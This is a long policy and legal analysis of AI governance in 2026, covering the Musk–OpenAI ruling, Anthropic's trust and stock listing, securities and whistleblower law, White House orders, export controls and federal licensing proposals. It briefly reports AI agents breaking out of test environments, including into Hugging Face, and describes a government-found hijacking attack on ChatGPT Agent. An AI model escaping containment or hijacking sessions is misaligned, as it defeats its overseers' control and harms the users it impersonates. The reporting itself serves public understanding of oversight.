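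The trial in Oakland lasted three weeks. On May 18, 2026, the nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and they never got past the first question on the verdict form, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the verdict as the court's own and dismissed the claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The court therefore did not decide whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reported that the jury also didn't reach the claim against Microsoft or OpenAI's defense that Musk had acted improperly by trying to hire away its staff.

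Musk had three years to sue, so he could not sue over a wrong that he knew about, or should have known about, before August 2021. OpenAI had set up its for-profit arm two years before that date. Musk last contributed four years before the suit, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit*.

His lawyer reserved the right to appeal, but the judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult (Fortune, 2026). She said "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the jury's finding (Michigan Public, 2026), and appeals courts seldom overturn findings of fact. Even a successful appeal on timing would only reopen the argument about the mission.

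The deadline is a problem for anyone suing over a founding mission, because organizations usually drift from their missions in small steps. A donor who sued in 2019 would probably have heard that the nonprofit still controlled everything. A donor who waited until the change was obvious might have waited too long, as Musk did. Most people with an interest in OpenAI's mission never gave it any money, so they could not sue as donors.

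California's attorney general has ten years to bring a comparable claim, so the problem mainly affects private plaintiffs. A dissenting director may also be able to sue. In *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians* (1964), California's Supreme Court let a minority of a charity's trustees sue the majority for misusing its assets. Kolter or Christiano might be able to do the same, although OpenAI could argue that Delaware law applies.

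### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic has never been a charity, so no attorney general supervises its mission as one would a charity's. It is a Delaware public benefit corporation. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity."

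A duty to balance protects careful directors better than it restrains careless ones. If stockholders complained about the six-week training delay, the directors could answer that the law requires them to consider more than profit. But if the directors rushed a model out, they would usually pass a Delaware court's review, which would ask only whether they were informed and disinterested, and whether any person of sound judgment could have approved the decision.

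The Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to make it more likely that Anthropic has careful directors. Anthropic set up the trust in 2023 and gave it special Class T stock, which now lets it elect and remove four of the seven directors. The trust is designed to have five trustees with no financial stake in the company, who serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. The newest is the Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). Anthropic's founders helped choose the first trustees. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas told Stokel-Walker that this could help preserve the company's mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence.

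To stop a release, the trustees would probably have to persuade or replace the directors, who would then have to overrule or dismiss the chief executive. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the registration statement expressly denies the trust authority over day-to-day management or strategy. Frazier had seen no explicit requirement that management defer to the board on whether to release a dangerous model. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, reports that the trust can also block some important company decisions, but Anthropic has not disclosed the terms.

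In practice, the trust has not always had a majority on the board. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), in early October the trust had filled only three of its four seats, while stockholders had filled all three of theirs. If the board had split along those lines over a release, Dario Amodei would have decided it, because the chief executive breaks ties.

Outsiders also can't tell exactly how easily someone could change the trust, because the trust agreement is not public. According to loops, the company's charter before the listing required the consent of the trust and a supermajority of several classes of shares to convert Class T stock into ordinary stock. But Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' agreement. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that the founders and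 employees together can overrule the trust under the new structure. Mowshowitz also thinks the trust looks more like a body for good governance in general than one for AI safety.

### What the stock market listing changes

Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026. The seven co-founders control a single Class F share that carries 50.1 percent of the votes on general stockholder matters, including the election of the three directors the trust doesn't choose. Issuing more ordinary shares does not dilute that voting power. Public investors therefore can't vote out the leadership for being too cautious or too reckless. According to Popular AI, if most of the remaining founders can't agree on how to vote, the Class F votes generally follow those of the ordinary shares.

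Anthropic's board will divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms after most of the founders have gone and the Class F share has lapsed, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report carried by KSL. That would slow a hostile takeover. Nasdaq exempts Anthropic from some of its independence rules because the trust controls most of the board. Anthropic has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the nominations and governance committee.

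Public investors do gain an easier route to court. Under Delaware law, stockholders can sue to enforce a public benefit corporation's duty to balance only if they own, alone or together, at least 2 percent of its shares. At the $1.5 trillion valuation Reuters expected, that would be roughly

0.02 × $1.5 trillion = $30 billion.

In a listed company, shareholders can also sue if they own shares worth $2 million, when that is less than the usual minimum. The minimum stake has therefore fallen by a factor of about 15,000, and a small pension fund could now bring a case that only a few giant investors could have brought before. The court would still apply the lenient test for directors' decisions. People who own no shares can't sue over the duty at all, even if a decision harms them badly.

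Some scholars doubt that companies should give power to guardians of a mission. Fortune (2026) describes a paper that warns of a "Ben & Jerry's risk," in which the guardians harm investors and also bring about the opposite of what they wanted. When Unilever bought the ice cream company in 2000, it agreed to an independent board that could override it to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling in Israeli-occupied territory. Unilever sold the Israeli business to a local licensee, which kept selling there. The board sued, but a judge refused to block the sale and the parties settled.

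An AI trust could fail in a similar way if it stopped a release and the researchers left for a less careful competitor. OpenAI nearly lost its staff in November 2023, when Microsoft offered jobs to them and Altman.

### Suing over a public statement

A company that sells shares must not mislead the people who buy them. Investors who can trace their shares to a public offering can sue the company over a materially false statement in its registration statement without proving that it meant to deceive. To hold the company liable for later statements, investors must show that it knew the truth or recklessly ignored it.

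Regulators can use the same laws. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, the company assured the public that the plane was safe. The Securities and Exchange Commission alleged that Boeing already knew its flight control software posed a continuing safety problem, and in 2022 Boeing paid $200 million to settle, without admitting or denying the charge.

Whether a broken promise counts as fraud on investors depends a good deal on its wording. In *Retail Wholesale v. Hewlett-Packard* (2017), the Ninth Circuit treated a corporate code of ethics as aspirational, so the chief executive's violations of it did not make it fraudulent. In a company's framework, "we will run this test before release" is easier to prove false than "we take safety seriously," so the company's lawyers have a reason to prefer the second. A promise about the future is also fraudulent only if the company didn't mean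 it when it made it.

Another reason securities law is a poor fit is that private investors generally have to show that they lost money when the truth came out. A company that skips a safeguard and ships a profitable model a month early may not cost its investors anything unless there is an accident.

A state can sue a company under consumer protection law even if the company's share price has not fallen. In 2024 the attorney general of Texas settled with Pieces Technologies, which sold hospitals a generative AI tool that summarized patients' records. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000, and the state alleged that this was probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty, but agreed to explain how it calculated such figures. The eight states that sued OpenAI in October 2026 rely on the same kind of law, including in their claim about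 the company's pledge of computing power for safety research.

Penalties for breaking a promise can become much larger once the promise is part of an order. The Federal Trade Commission accused Facebook of breaking its privacy promises and in 2012 imposed an order against further deception, with no fine. In 2019 Facebook paid $5 billion to settle charges that it had violated the order. A broken safety promise would probably cost an AI company that much only if the company were already under a comparable order.

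### What employees can do

All of these suits depend on someone finding out that the company broke its promise, and its employees are best placed to know. SB 53 forbids a frontier developer from retaliating against certain employees who report a violation of the act, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with power to act. The protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who noticed the same problem might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue over it, but cannot make the company keep its safety promise.

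Companies have also tried to keep former employees quiet. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements never to criticize it, and those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that the company would act responsibly, refused to sign. OpenAI abandoned the practice after journalists reported it. That July, whistleblowers asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to investigate OpenAI's agreements.

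The Securities and Exchange Commission forbids companies to obstruct people who want to report possible securities violations to it. It brought its first case under that rule in 2015, against the engineering company KBR, which had threatened to discipline witnesses who discussed its internal investigations without permission. KBR paid a small penalty of $130,000 and had to change its confidentiality agreements.

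Anthropic's stock listing brings its employees under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which protects staff of public companies who report what they reasonably believe is fraud on shareholders. An employee who thought Anthropic had misdescribed its safeguards to investors could now use that law, even without a safety role.

### Have these powers ever stopped a release?

Neither OpenAI's committee nor Anthropic's trust is publicly known to have blocked a model. Weissman said in October 2025 that there was "no evidence of the nonprofit ever imposing its values on the for-profit." Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to fire Altman, has said the board learned about the 2022 launch of ChatGPT from Twitter. If so, the board had no chance to stop the release. As far as is known, management ordered the pauses and delays of 2026.

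Defenders of these structures can reply that a veto works best when nobody has to use it, because managers who expect a refusal will fix the model first. Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that his committee could request delays until the company had met certain conditions, but he declined to say whether it had ever halted a release, citing confidentiality. His position is reasonable for the chair of a committee that reviews security weaknesses, but outsiders can't tell whether the committee often gets its way in private or approves everything. Stokel-Walker quotes Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, as saying it is "really hard to know how well a company is governed" when it has to publish so little.

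California Attorney General Rob Bonta is in a better position to find out how many releases the committee has delayed or refused. Under the memorandum with OpenAI, his office is entitled to meet senior OpenAI executives every quarter and directors from the foundation twice a year. He could ask them for the number, though the memorandum does not require him to publish it.

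## What power does the White House have over frontier models without a licensing law?

President Trump has obtained voluntary safety promises from six companies, including OpenAI. California, by contrast, can take OpenAI to court if the company breaks its memorandum with the state. The Trump administration also has powers that Congress granted for other purposes. In June 2026, its use of export controls forced Anthropic to disable two new models for more than two weeks.

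### The June order

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. Less than two weeks earlier, he had postponed a White House ceremony because of his concerns about a similar policy, according to *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026). Most of the order is about defending computer networks, as the task list in the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* shows. Only section 3 deals with the release of new models.

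That section, printed in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring how well a model can carry out cyberattacks and to design a voluntary framework for developers. The measure includes a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model." The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs electronic spying and protects military networks, decides which models are over the threshold. Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model is covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and help choose the "trusted partners" who will get it early.

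The order counts the 30 days back from the planned release to trusted partners, though news reports often describe them as a review before public release. If a company planned to give its partners a model on March 1 and release it to the public on April 15, the government could have it from January 30, 75 days before the public. Thirty days is a maximum, so a company that gave the government the model for a single afternoon would arguably have taken part. The order doesn't make clear how to count the days for a company that has no trusted partners and releases directly to the public.

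The draft that Trump rejected in May allowed up to 90 days for review, and some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's analysis, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). For a company that releases a new model every 120 days, a 90-day review would take up three-quarters of the cycle and a 30-day review a quarter, though the company could do other work on the model during the review.

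Section 3(c) of the order provides that nothing in section 3 authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This is narrower than a ban, because it covers only what section 3 authorizes, and a later clause preserves every power that agencies have under other laws. The order also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a company under pressure to hold back a model could not sue under section 3(c).

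Some of Trump's usual allies noticed the ambiguity. In *Trump EO on AI recognizes innovation imperative but leaves room for overreach*, Wayne Crews of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, praised the order's rejection of licensing but saw hints of a growing government role in identifying frontier models and selecting partners.

### A framework the public can't read

The 60 days ended on August 1, and the White House announced two days later that the framework was complete. On August 4 it showed a draft to OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and other companies, according to Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, but the public does not know which models it covers or who the trusted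 partners are. The administration had not published the framework by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

It makes sense to keep the test secret, because a developer who knew the questions could train a model to score just below the threshold, and foreign governments would learn which kinds of attack the NSA worries about most. But that doesn't explain why the procedure is secret too. The Next Web noted that the benchmarks and the threshold are classified but the framework is not. Without access to the framework, outsiders can't tell whether a company has skipped the review, or what officials are supposed to do when a model does alarmingly well on the test.

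Secrecy is also harder on small developers. A source told Fortune that only a handful of companies were in the room. A company that wasn't there may have to approach the government just to find out whether the framework applies to its model.

### What CAISI tests

The Commerce Department already had a testing program, run by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute and signed its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed later. The agreements let CAISI test models before and after release, according to Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*, and developers frequently supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. Those versions show what a model could do for someone who got past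 its safeguards. CAISI focuses on national security risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

All five companies had submitted models before the June order, according to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), from the law firm Ropes & Gray, calls the order the administration's first direct engagement with testing before deployment, which seems to overlook CAISI. The order added a classified test and gave the NSA a much bigger role. Under the order, officials consult the commerce secretary through the head of CAISI's parent agency, but the NSA's director makes the decision.

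When CAISI finds a problem, it tells the developer. In 2025 its staff found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates websites for its user. An attacker who combined the flaws with a trick for hijacking the agent could take control of the session and impersonate the user on other sites. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI reported fixing the flaws within one business day.

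That is a good result, and it would have been hard to get without the trust that a voluntary program allows. But the fix was easy, and OpenAI wanted to make it. CAISI can't fine a company or order it to delay a release. If a repair would take three months and a rival were about to release a similar model, the company could release its own model without the repair.

### The September accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and six companies signed a two-page document. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) gives its title as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) reports that the White House also called the document the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities.

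The signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Reports from September list xAI, now part of SpaceX, and Elon Musk signed for it. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, did not sign.

The companies made four commitments, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes:

- Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, covering cyber, biological and chemical risks, and that keep it from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways.
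- An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls.
- An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company fixes what they find.

Banks organize their risk controls in much the same way. The arrangement suits a company that knows what its controls should achieve, but the accord sets no level of danger at which a company must stop. An auditor could truthfully report that a company's controls work as designed even if the design is poor.

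The accord covers training, which most of the state rules regulate only indirectly. It also calls for the companies to meet regularly to agree on standards, but does not protect them from antitrust suits like the one the subscribers have brought.

Duball reported that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing." Mark Zuckerberg of Meta presented it as a start. According to the text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, though Trump still opposes federal legislation.

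### The dates set on December 3

The accord had no deadlines. A White House task force, officially the Super Intelligence Force, agreed on some with the companies on December 3. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do | Commitment it belongs to |
|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | Internal controls |
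| December 31, 2026 | Form a team to monitor model safety | Internal team |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Outside audit |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls in place | Internal controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance | Board oversight |

The companies face no penalty for missing any of these deadlines. A state attorney general might treat some missed deadlines as deceptive promises to consumers, but the wording of the last one is especially soft. In the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies "will aim to" have the committee meet, so a company that tried and failed to hold a meeting would have kept its word.

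The companies will hire their auditors a month before they must have standards for them to apply. Stan points out that there is no deadline for finishing an audit. Anthropic and OpenAI may be able to meet the hiring deadline by naming evaluators they had already chosen. Even so, all six companies should have an outside auditor a year before Illinois requires one, which could be a real change for Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX.

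Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force. One of its vice chairs is Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, though Trump did not name that agency among those that would deal with misuse of AI. The task force adopted its charter on October 15 and has 120 days to work out how the government should handle AI (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). That gives it until about February 12, 2027. It has commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability."

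### Has the government held back a model?

In *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), the AI policy publication Transformer claims that Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would require approval before release, would formalize the administration's current approach. Officials' actions give this claim some support, even though the text of the June order seems to contradict it by making the review voluntary and disclaiming any authority for licensing.

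The best evidence of the White House's power is the ban on Anthropic's models. Anthropic had itself chosen to keep an earlier model, Mythos, from the public because it was so good at finding weaknesses in software. In June it released Fable 5, a version for general use, and the administration put export controls on it for fear that foreign adversaries might use it to attack American companies and infrastructure, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026). The controls also covered Mythos 5, and by June 14 Anthropic had had to disable both models.

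The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on June 30 after reviewing the national security concerns, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026). The Jerusalem Post reported in *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department* that Anthropic began restoring access on July 1. The government had still not told the company the reason for the controls, according to *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026).

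Export controls can stop a model from being offered even inside the United States, because sharing controlled technology with a foreign citizen there can count as an export. A company with millions of users can't easily check everyone's citizenship, which may be why Anthropic had to disable the models. The Commerce Department can also impose a control on a single company by letter, without first publishing a rule. In April 2025, it used this power to require Nvidia to get a license to sell its H20 chip to China.

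Anthropic might have had a decent legal argument. Commerce has previously advised that letting a foreign customer use software over the internet is not an export, and people who use Claude don't receive its weights. But Congress has exempted export control decisions from the usual procedure for challenging an agency in court. A company would mostly have to rely on constitutional claims or show that the department had plainly exceeded its powers, and the ban might end before a judge ruled.

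The evidence for a second case is much weaker. SiliconANGLE reported in August that the White House had told OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, but gave no reason or legal basis for the instruction. Developers sometimes release models in stages by choice, so it is hard to know how much the instruction changed.

Transformer is right that officials have been willing to decide whether the public may use a model. But a licensing law would apply to every developer it covered, before release, and would presumably have to state what a company must show. In June the government acted against one company, after release, without explaining its reasons to that company. If Anthropic had to satisfy Commerce that the models were safe before restoring them, the department was acting much like a licensing agency, but without published criteria.

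The ban also makes the voluntary review look less voluntary. A developer that declines it now knows what Commerce can do. On sales days alone the threat is fairly weak, because a company that skipped a 30-day review and then lost 17 days to a ban would still be

30 − 17 = 13 days

ahead. But business customers who lose a model overnight may not come back, and nobody can promise that the next ban will be as short.

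### Contracts, emergency powers and pressure

The government is also a large customer. In May 2026 the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their products on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). A contract can require tests, security measures or changes to a model, and the government can end it if the company doesn't comply. Contracts give the government power only over companies that want its business, and those companies can usually sell the public a different version of the model.

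The president can use emergency powers on companies that don't want to cooperate, but those powers are poorly suited to stopping a release. The Defense Production Act lets the president require a company to accept government orders and fill them before anyone else's. Biden used the act's information-gathering powers for his 2023 reporting rule, and Trump could probably do the same while Congress keeps the act in force. It is much less clear that a president could use a power to make companies produce things to stop them from producing something. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress. A president who ordered a halt to training without such authority would face the same objection.

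The White House can pressure developers without a statute. An official can call a chief executive, and a company that hopes for contracts or export licenses has good reason to do what the official asks. The First Amendment limits this pressure somewhat. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a regulator may not threaten companies to make them punish or suppress someone's speech. But to rely on that ruling, a developer would have to argue that releasing a model is speech and be willing to sue the government, and a company that quietly delays a launch by two weeks is unlikely to do either.

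### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic was willing to sue, and its dispute with the Pentagon is the best test yet of how far the government can go with a developer that refuses its requests.

In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million. It later insisted on terms allowing it to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic objected to mass surveillance within the United States and autonomous weapons (Piracy Monitor, *US framework finalized, for testing AI platforms’ ability to run cyber attacks*). Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, threatened to use the Defense Production Act or to label the company a supply chain risk. On February 27, 2026, after Anthropic still refused, Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the supply chain risk label.

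Losing the contract was not the main danger. Anthropic's revenue was then running at about $14 billion a year, so even if the Pentagon had paid the full amount in one year, the contract would have been worth only

$200 million / $14 billion ≈ 1.4 percent

of it. The label was more serious, because Hegseth also said that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic. Many of the largest companies in the country are military contractors. Anthropic told a court that the government's actions could cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026.

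Congress wrote the supply chain laws mainly to deal with adversaries who might use products the government buys to sabotage or spy on its systems. The Pentagon relied on two of these laws, which have different routes to court, so Anthropic brought two cases in March.

Anthropic won the first ruling on March 26, when Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco issued a preliminary injunction against Trump's directive and the label imposed under one of the statutes. She found that the government had probably retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing it in public, which the First Amendment forbids, and had probably misused the statute. Trump's boast that he "fired them like dogs," which Piracy Monitor quotes, does not help the government argue that this was an ordinary purchasing decision. But Lin did not require the Pentagon to keep using Claude, and the Pentagon, like any customer,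 can stop buying a product because it dislikes the terms.

In Anthropic's second case, the federal appeals court in Washington declined on April 8 to suspend the label under the other statute while it considered the case. The judges accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer harm, but gave more weight to the military's control over its own technology in wartime. They scheduled argument for May 19. Meanwhile, the Pentagon could keep excluding Anthropic from its contracts, though Lin's injunction still blocked the wider ban. The government appealed that injunction.

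Both rulings were preliminary. As of early December 2026, it is unclear whether either appeals court has reached a final decision, so the label's legality remains uncertain. If Lin's reasoning is upheld, the government will be free to stop buying from a developer but not to turn other customers against it because of what the developer said.

The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026) describes the White House as taking a regulatory approach to Anthropic despite the administration's commitment to deregulation. A safety regulator would normally ask a company for more safeguards, but here the government wanted Anthropic to remove restrictions. In June, however, it stopped the company's models because they might be dangerous in the wrong hands. The government can use contracts and export controls for either aim because the laws behind them set no standard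 for how safe a model should be.

Anthropic has kept dealing with the administration. It attended the August meeting on the secret framework and signed the accord in September. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who led the negotiations that broke down in February, is now a vice chair of the task force. He attended the December 3 meeting where Anthropic agreed to hire an auditor.

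## What would a federal license require, and who has proposed one?

When the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to disable two models in June 2026, it published no criteria for restoring them. A licensing law would have to set such criteria in advance. Its drafters would have to decide what needs a license, who tests the models, what standard a model must meet, and what happens if the agency refuses a license or doesn't respond.

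The license could cover the company, the training run or the release of a model. Licensing the company is simplest, because the agency makes one decision and can revoke the license later, as a state can revoke a doctor's. But a well-run company can still train a dangerous model.

If each release needs a license, officials can test the finished model. This matters most for open-weight models, since nobody can recall the weights once people have downloaded them. But the company may have been using the model internally for months before release. The agents that broke into Hugging Face came from a test environment, so a license required only for release would not have stopped them.

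A license for the training run would come early enough, but nobody would yet know what the model could do. Officials could judge only the company's plan, including the size of the run, how the weights would be protected, and when the company would pause to test the model.

If the law requires an agency's approval, a slow agency delays a model's release, but if the agency can only object before a deadline, the developer can release the model once the deadline passes. In its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology criticizes a proposed framework that would have CAISI test every model before release, with no power to block one. Developers could release a model if CAISI missed its deadline, so the rule would bind only "in proportion to CAISI's capacity."

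### Drugs, aircraft and reactors

American drug law uses both defaults. A company that wants to test a new drug on people files a plan with the Food and Drug Administration and may start 30 days later unless the agency objects. To sell the drug, the company must wait for approval, however long that takes. The company runs and pays for the trials, and the agency's scientists review the data to decide whether there is substantial evidence that the drug works and whether its benefits outweigh its risks. If the agency refuses approval, it sends the company a list of problems to fix before trying again.

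The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies an aircraft's design, then the factory's production system, then each plane. Its standards are much more exact. A failure that would cause a catastrophe must be "extremely improbable," which the agency's guidance puts at about one in a billion flight hours. Nobody could establish that by test flights alone. If a failure has probability p in each trial, the number of trials without a failure that would give 95 percent confidence in that rate is

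n ≈ 3/p,

or about 3 billion hours. Engineers instead calculate the risk from the known failure rates of parts and the number of backups.

Nobody can yet break a language model into parts in that way, so its testers are left with the trials. If they run 100,000 simulated conversations without a dangerous reply, they can be 95 percent confident only that the true rate is below 3 in 100,000. With 800 million users who each have one conversation a week, that would still allow up to

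800,000,000 × 0.00003 = 24,000

dangerous replies a week. A regulator could write an aviation-style number into an AI license, but no company could show that it had met it.

Aviation also shows the risk of letting companies test their own products. The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and two of the planes later crashed, killing 346 people.

Nuclear power has the closest equivalent to separate licenses for training and release. Under the traditional procedure, a utility needs a permit to build a reactor and then a license to run it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission must find that the plant gives the public adequate protection. In *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1987), a federal appeals court held that the commission may not consider cost when it decides what is adequate.

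The second decision can be very expensive. In January 1984 a licensing board refused to license a nearly finished plant at Byron, Illinois, because it doubted the quality of the construction. The utility appealed, the board held more hearings, and the plant got its license later that year. In 1989 the commission introduced a combined license, which settles most questions before construction starts. That works because a reactor's design determines most of what it will do. An AI developer can't describe its model's abilities that far ahead, so a combined license would make little sense for AI.

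Car safety is an example of regulation without a license. The government sets standards, each manufacturer certifies that its own cars meet them, and regulators can order a recall if the cars don't. Manufacturers don't need government approval before selling a new car.

### Proposals from 2023 to 2025

Sam Altman put licensing on Congress's agenda on May 16, 2023, when he told a Senate subcommittee he would create an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and can take the license away. He also wanted independent audits and tests of whether a model could copy itself and escape; three years later, his company's agents left their test environment.

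In July 2023, Anderljung, Barnhart, Korinek and colleagues made a fuller case for the idea in *Frontier AI Regulation*. They identified three problems: dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse of a model after release, and the abilities spread quickly through theft, copying or open release. Each problem is a reason to act before release and perhaps before training. They proposed safety standards, registration and reporting, and ways to enforce compliance, with licensing as one option.

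Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, released a one-page framework that September. It proposed that an independent body license companies that build sophisticated general-purpose models, on condition that they manage risks, test before release and report incidents. The license would go to the developer and depend on whether it had these programs in place, rather than on how a particular model scored.

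In 2024 the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, proposed model legislation that included a permit system and emergency powers. Its director, quoted in Mowshowitz's *RTFB*, argued that private companies "lack the right incentives to address this risk fully." That December, a bill in the U.S. Congress, S. 5616, proposed an office in the Commerce Department to review the most capable models for extreme risks. Its sponsors also wanted to avoid rules that would keep new companies out.

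In September 2025, Hawley and Blumenthal made another proposal, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025). According to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, the Energy Department would have 90 days to set up a testing program for models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and a developer that didn't comply would pay at least $1 million a day. A minimum fine is unusual in this field, where most fines have a maximum.

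Whether this bill creates a license is debatable. It bars release by developers who don't take part in the program or don't hand over what the department asks for, but it doesn't set a passing score. A developer that cooperated fully and got alarming results could apparently still release its model. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025), however, describes the bill as keeping a model off the market until it meets safety criteria.

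The bill leaves the choice of a permanent system for later. Within 360 days, the Energy Department would have to recommend one to Congress, and it could include licensing, according to MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*. MIRI, a research institute that has long warned about superintelligence, notes approvingly that even nationalization is an option.

A year later, the two senators were still pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill, Solender (2026) reported on September 15 in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. Five days earlier, Gold (2026) had written in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill within a week. This may have been the same bill. No vote appears to have followed.

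### The FRONTIER Act licenses the auditors

Three Republicans and three Democrats, led by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925; LegiScan, *US HB9925*) in the House on July 23, 2026. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) would require only outside auditors to have a license.

Developers would have to register and file a disclosure statement nearly the same as New York's. The fine for operating without one would be $10,000 a day, ten times New York's. A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would run the system and would have no stated ground for refusing a complete form.

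The bill has three tiers, all starting at 10^26 FLOP. Any developer above that threshold must publish a report with each model and disclose serious incidents. A "large" developer has also spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years and had more than $50 million in revenue. This tier would include laboratories that spend heavily but have too little revenue to count as large under the state laws, though it would exclude a laboratory with no revenue. A "very large" developer has spent at least $10 billion and had more than $5 billion in revenue. Only very large developers must hire a licensed auditor, which the bill calls an independent verification organization.

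The under secretary may raise these thresholds but not lower them. If better methods make it possible to train a dangerous model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, only Congress could extend the act to cover it.

The auditor checks whether a company followed its own rules, as the Illinois auditor will, but must also assess at least every six months whether the company's protections are good enough. The test is whether a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given how likely and how large each is.

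That test resembles the one for drugs, but it has no upper limit on risk. Suppose a model would bring $50 billion in benefits and has a 1 in 500 chance of contributing to a $10 trillion catastrophe. The expected loss is

1/500 × $10 trillion = $20 billion,

so the model passes. If five companies each released one such model a year for ten years, all 50 would pass, and the chance of at least one catastrophe would be

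1 − (499/500)^50 ≈ 9.5 percent.

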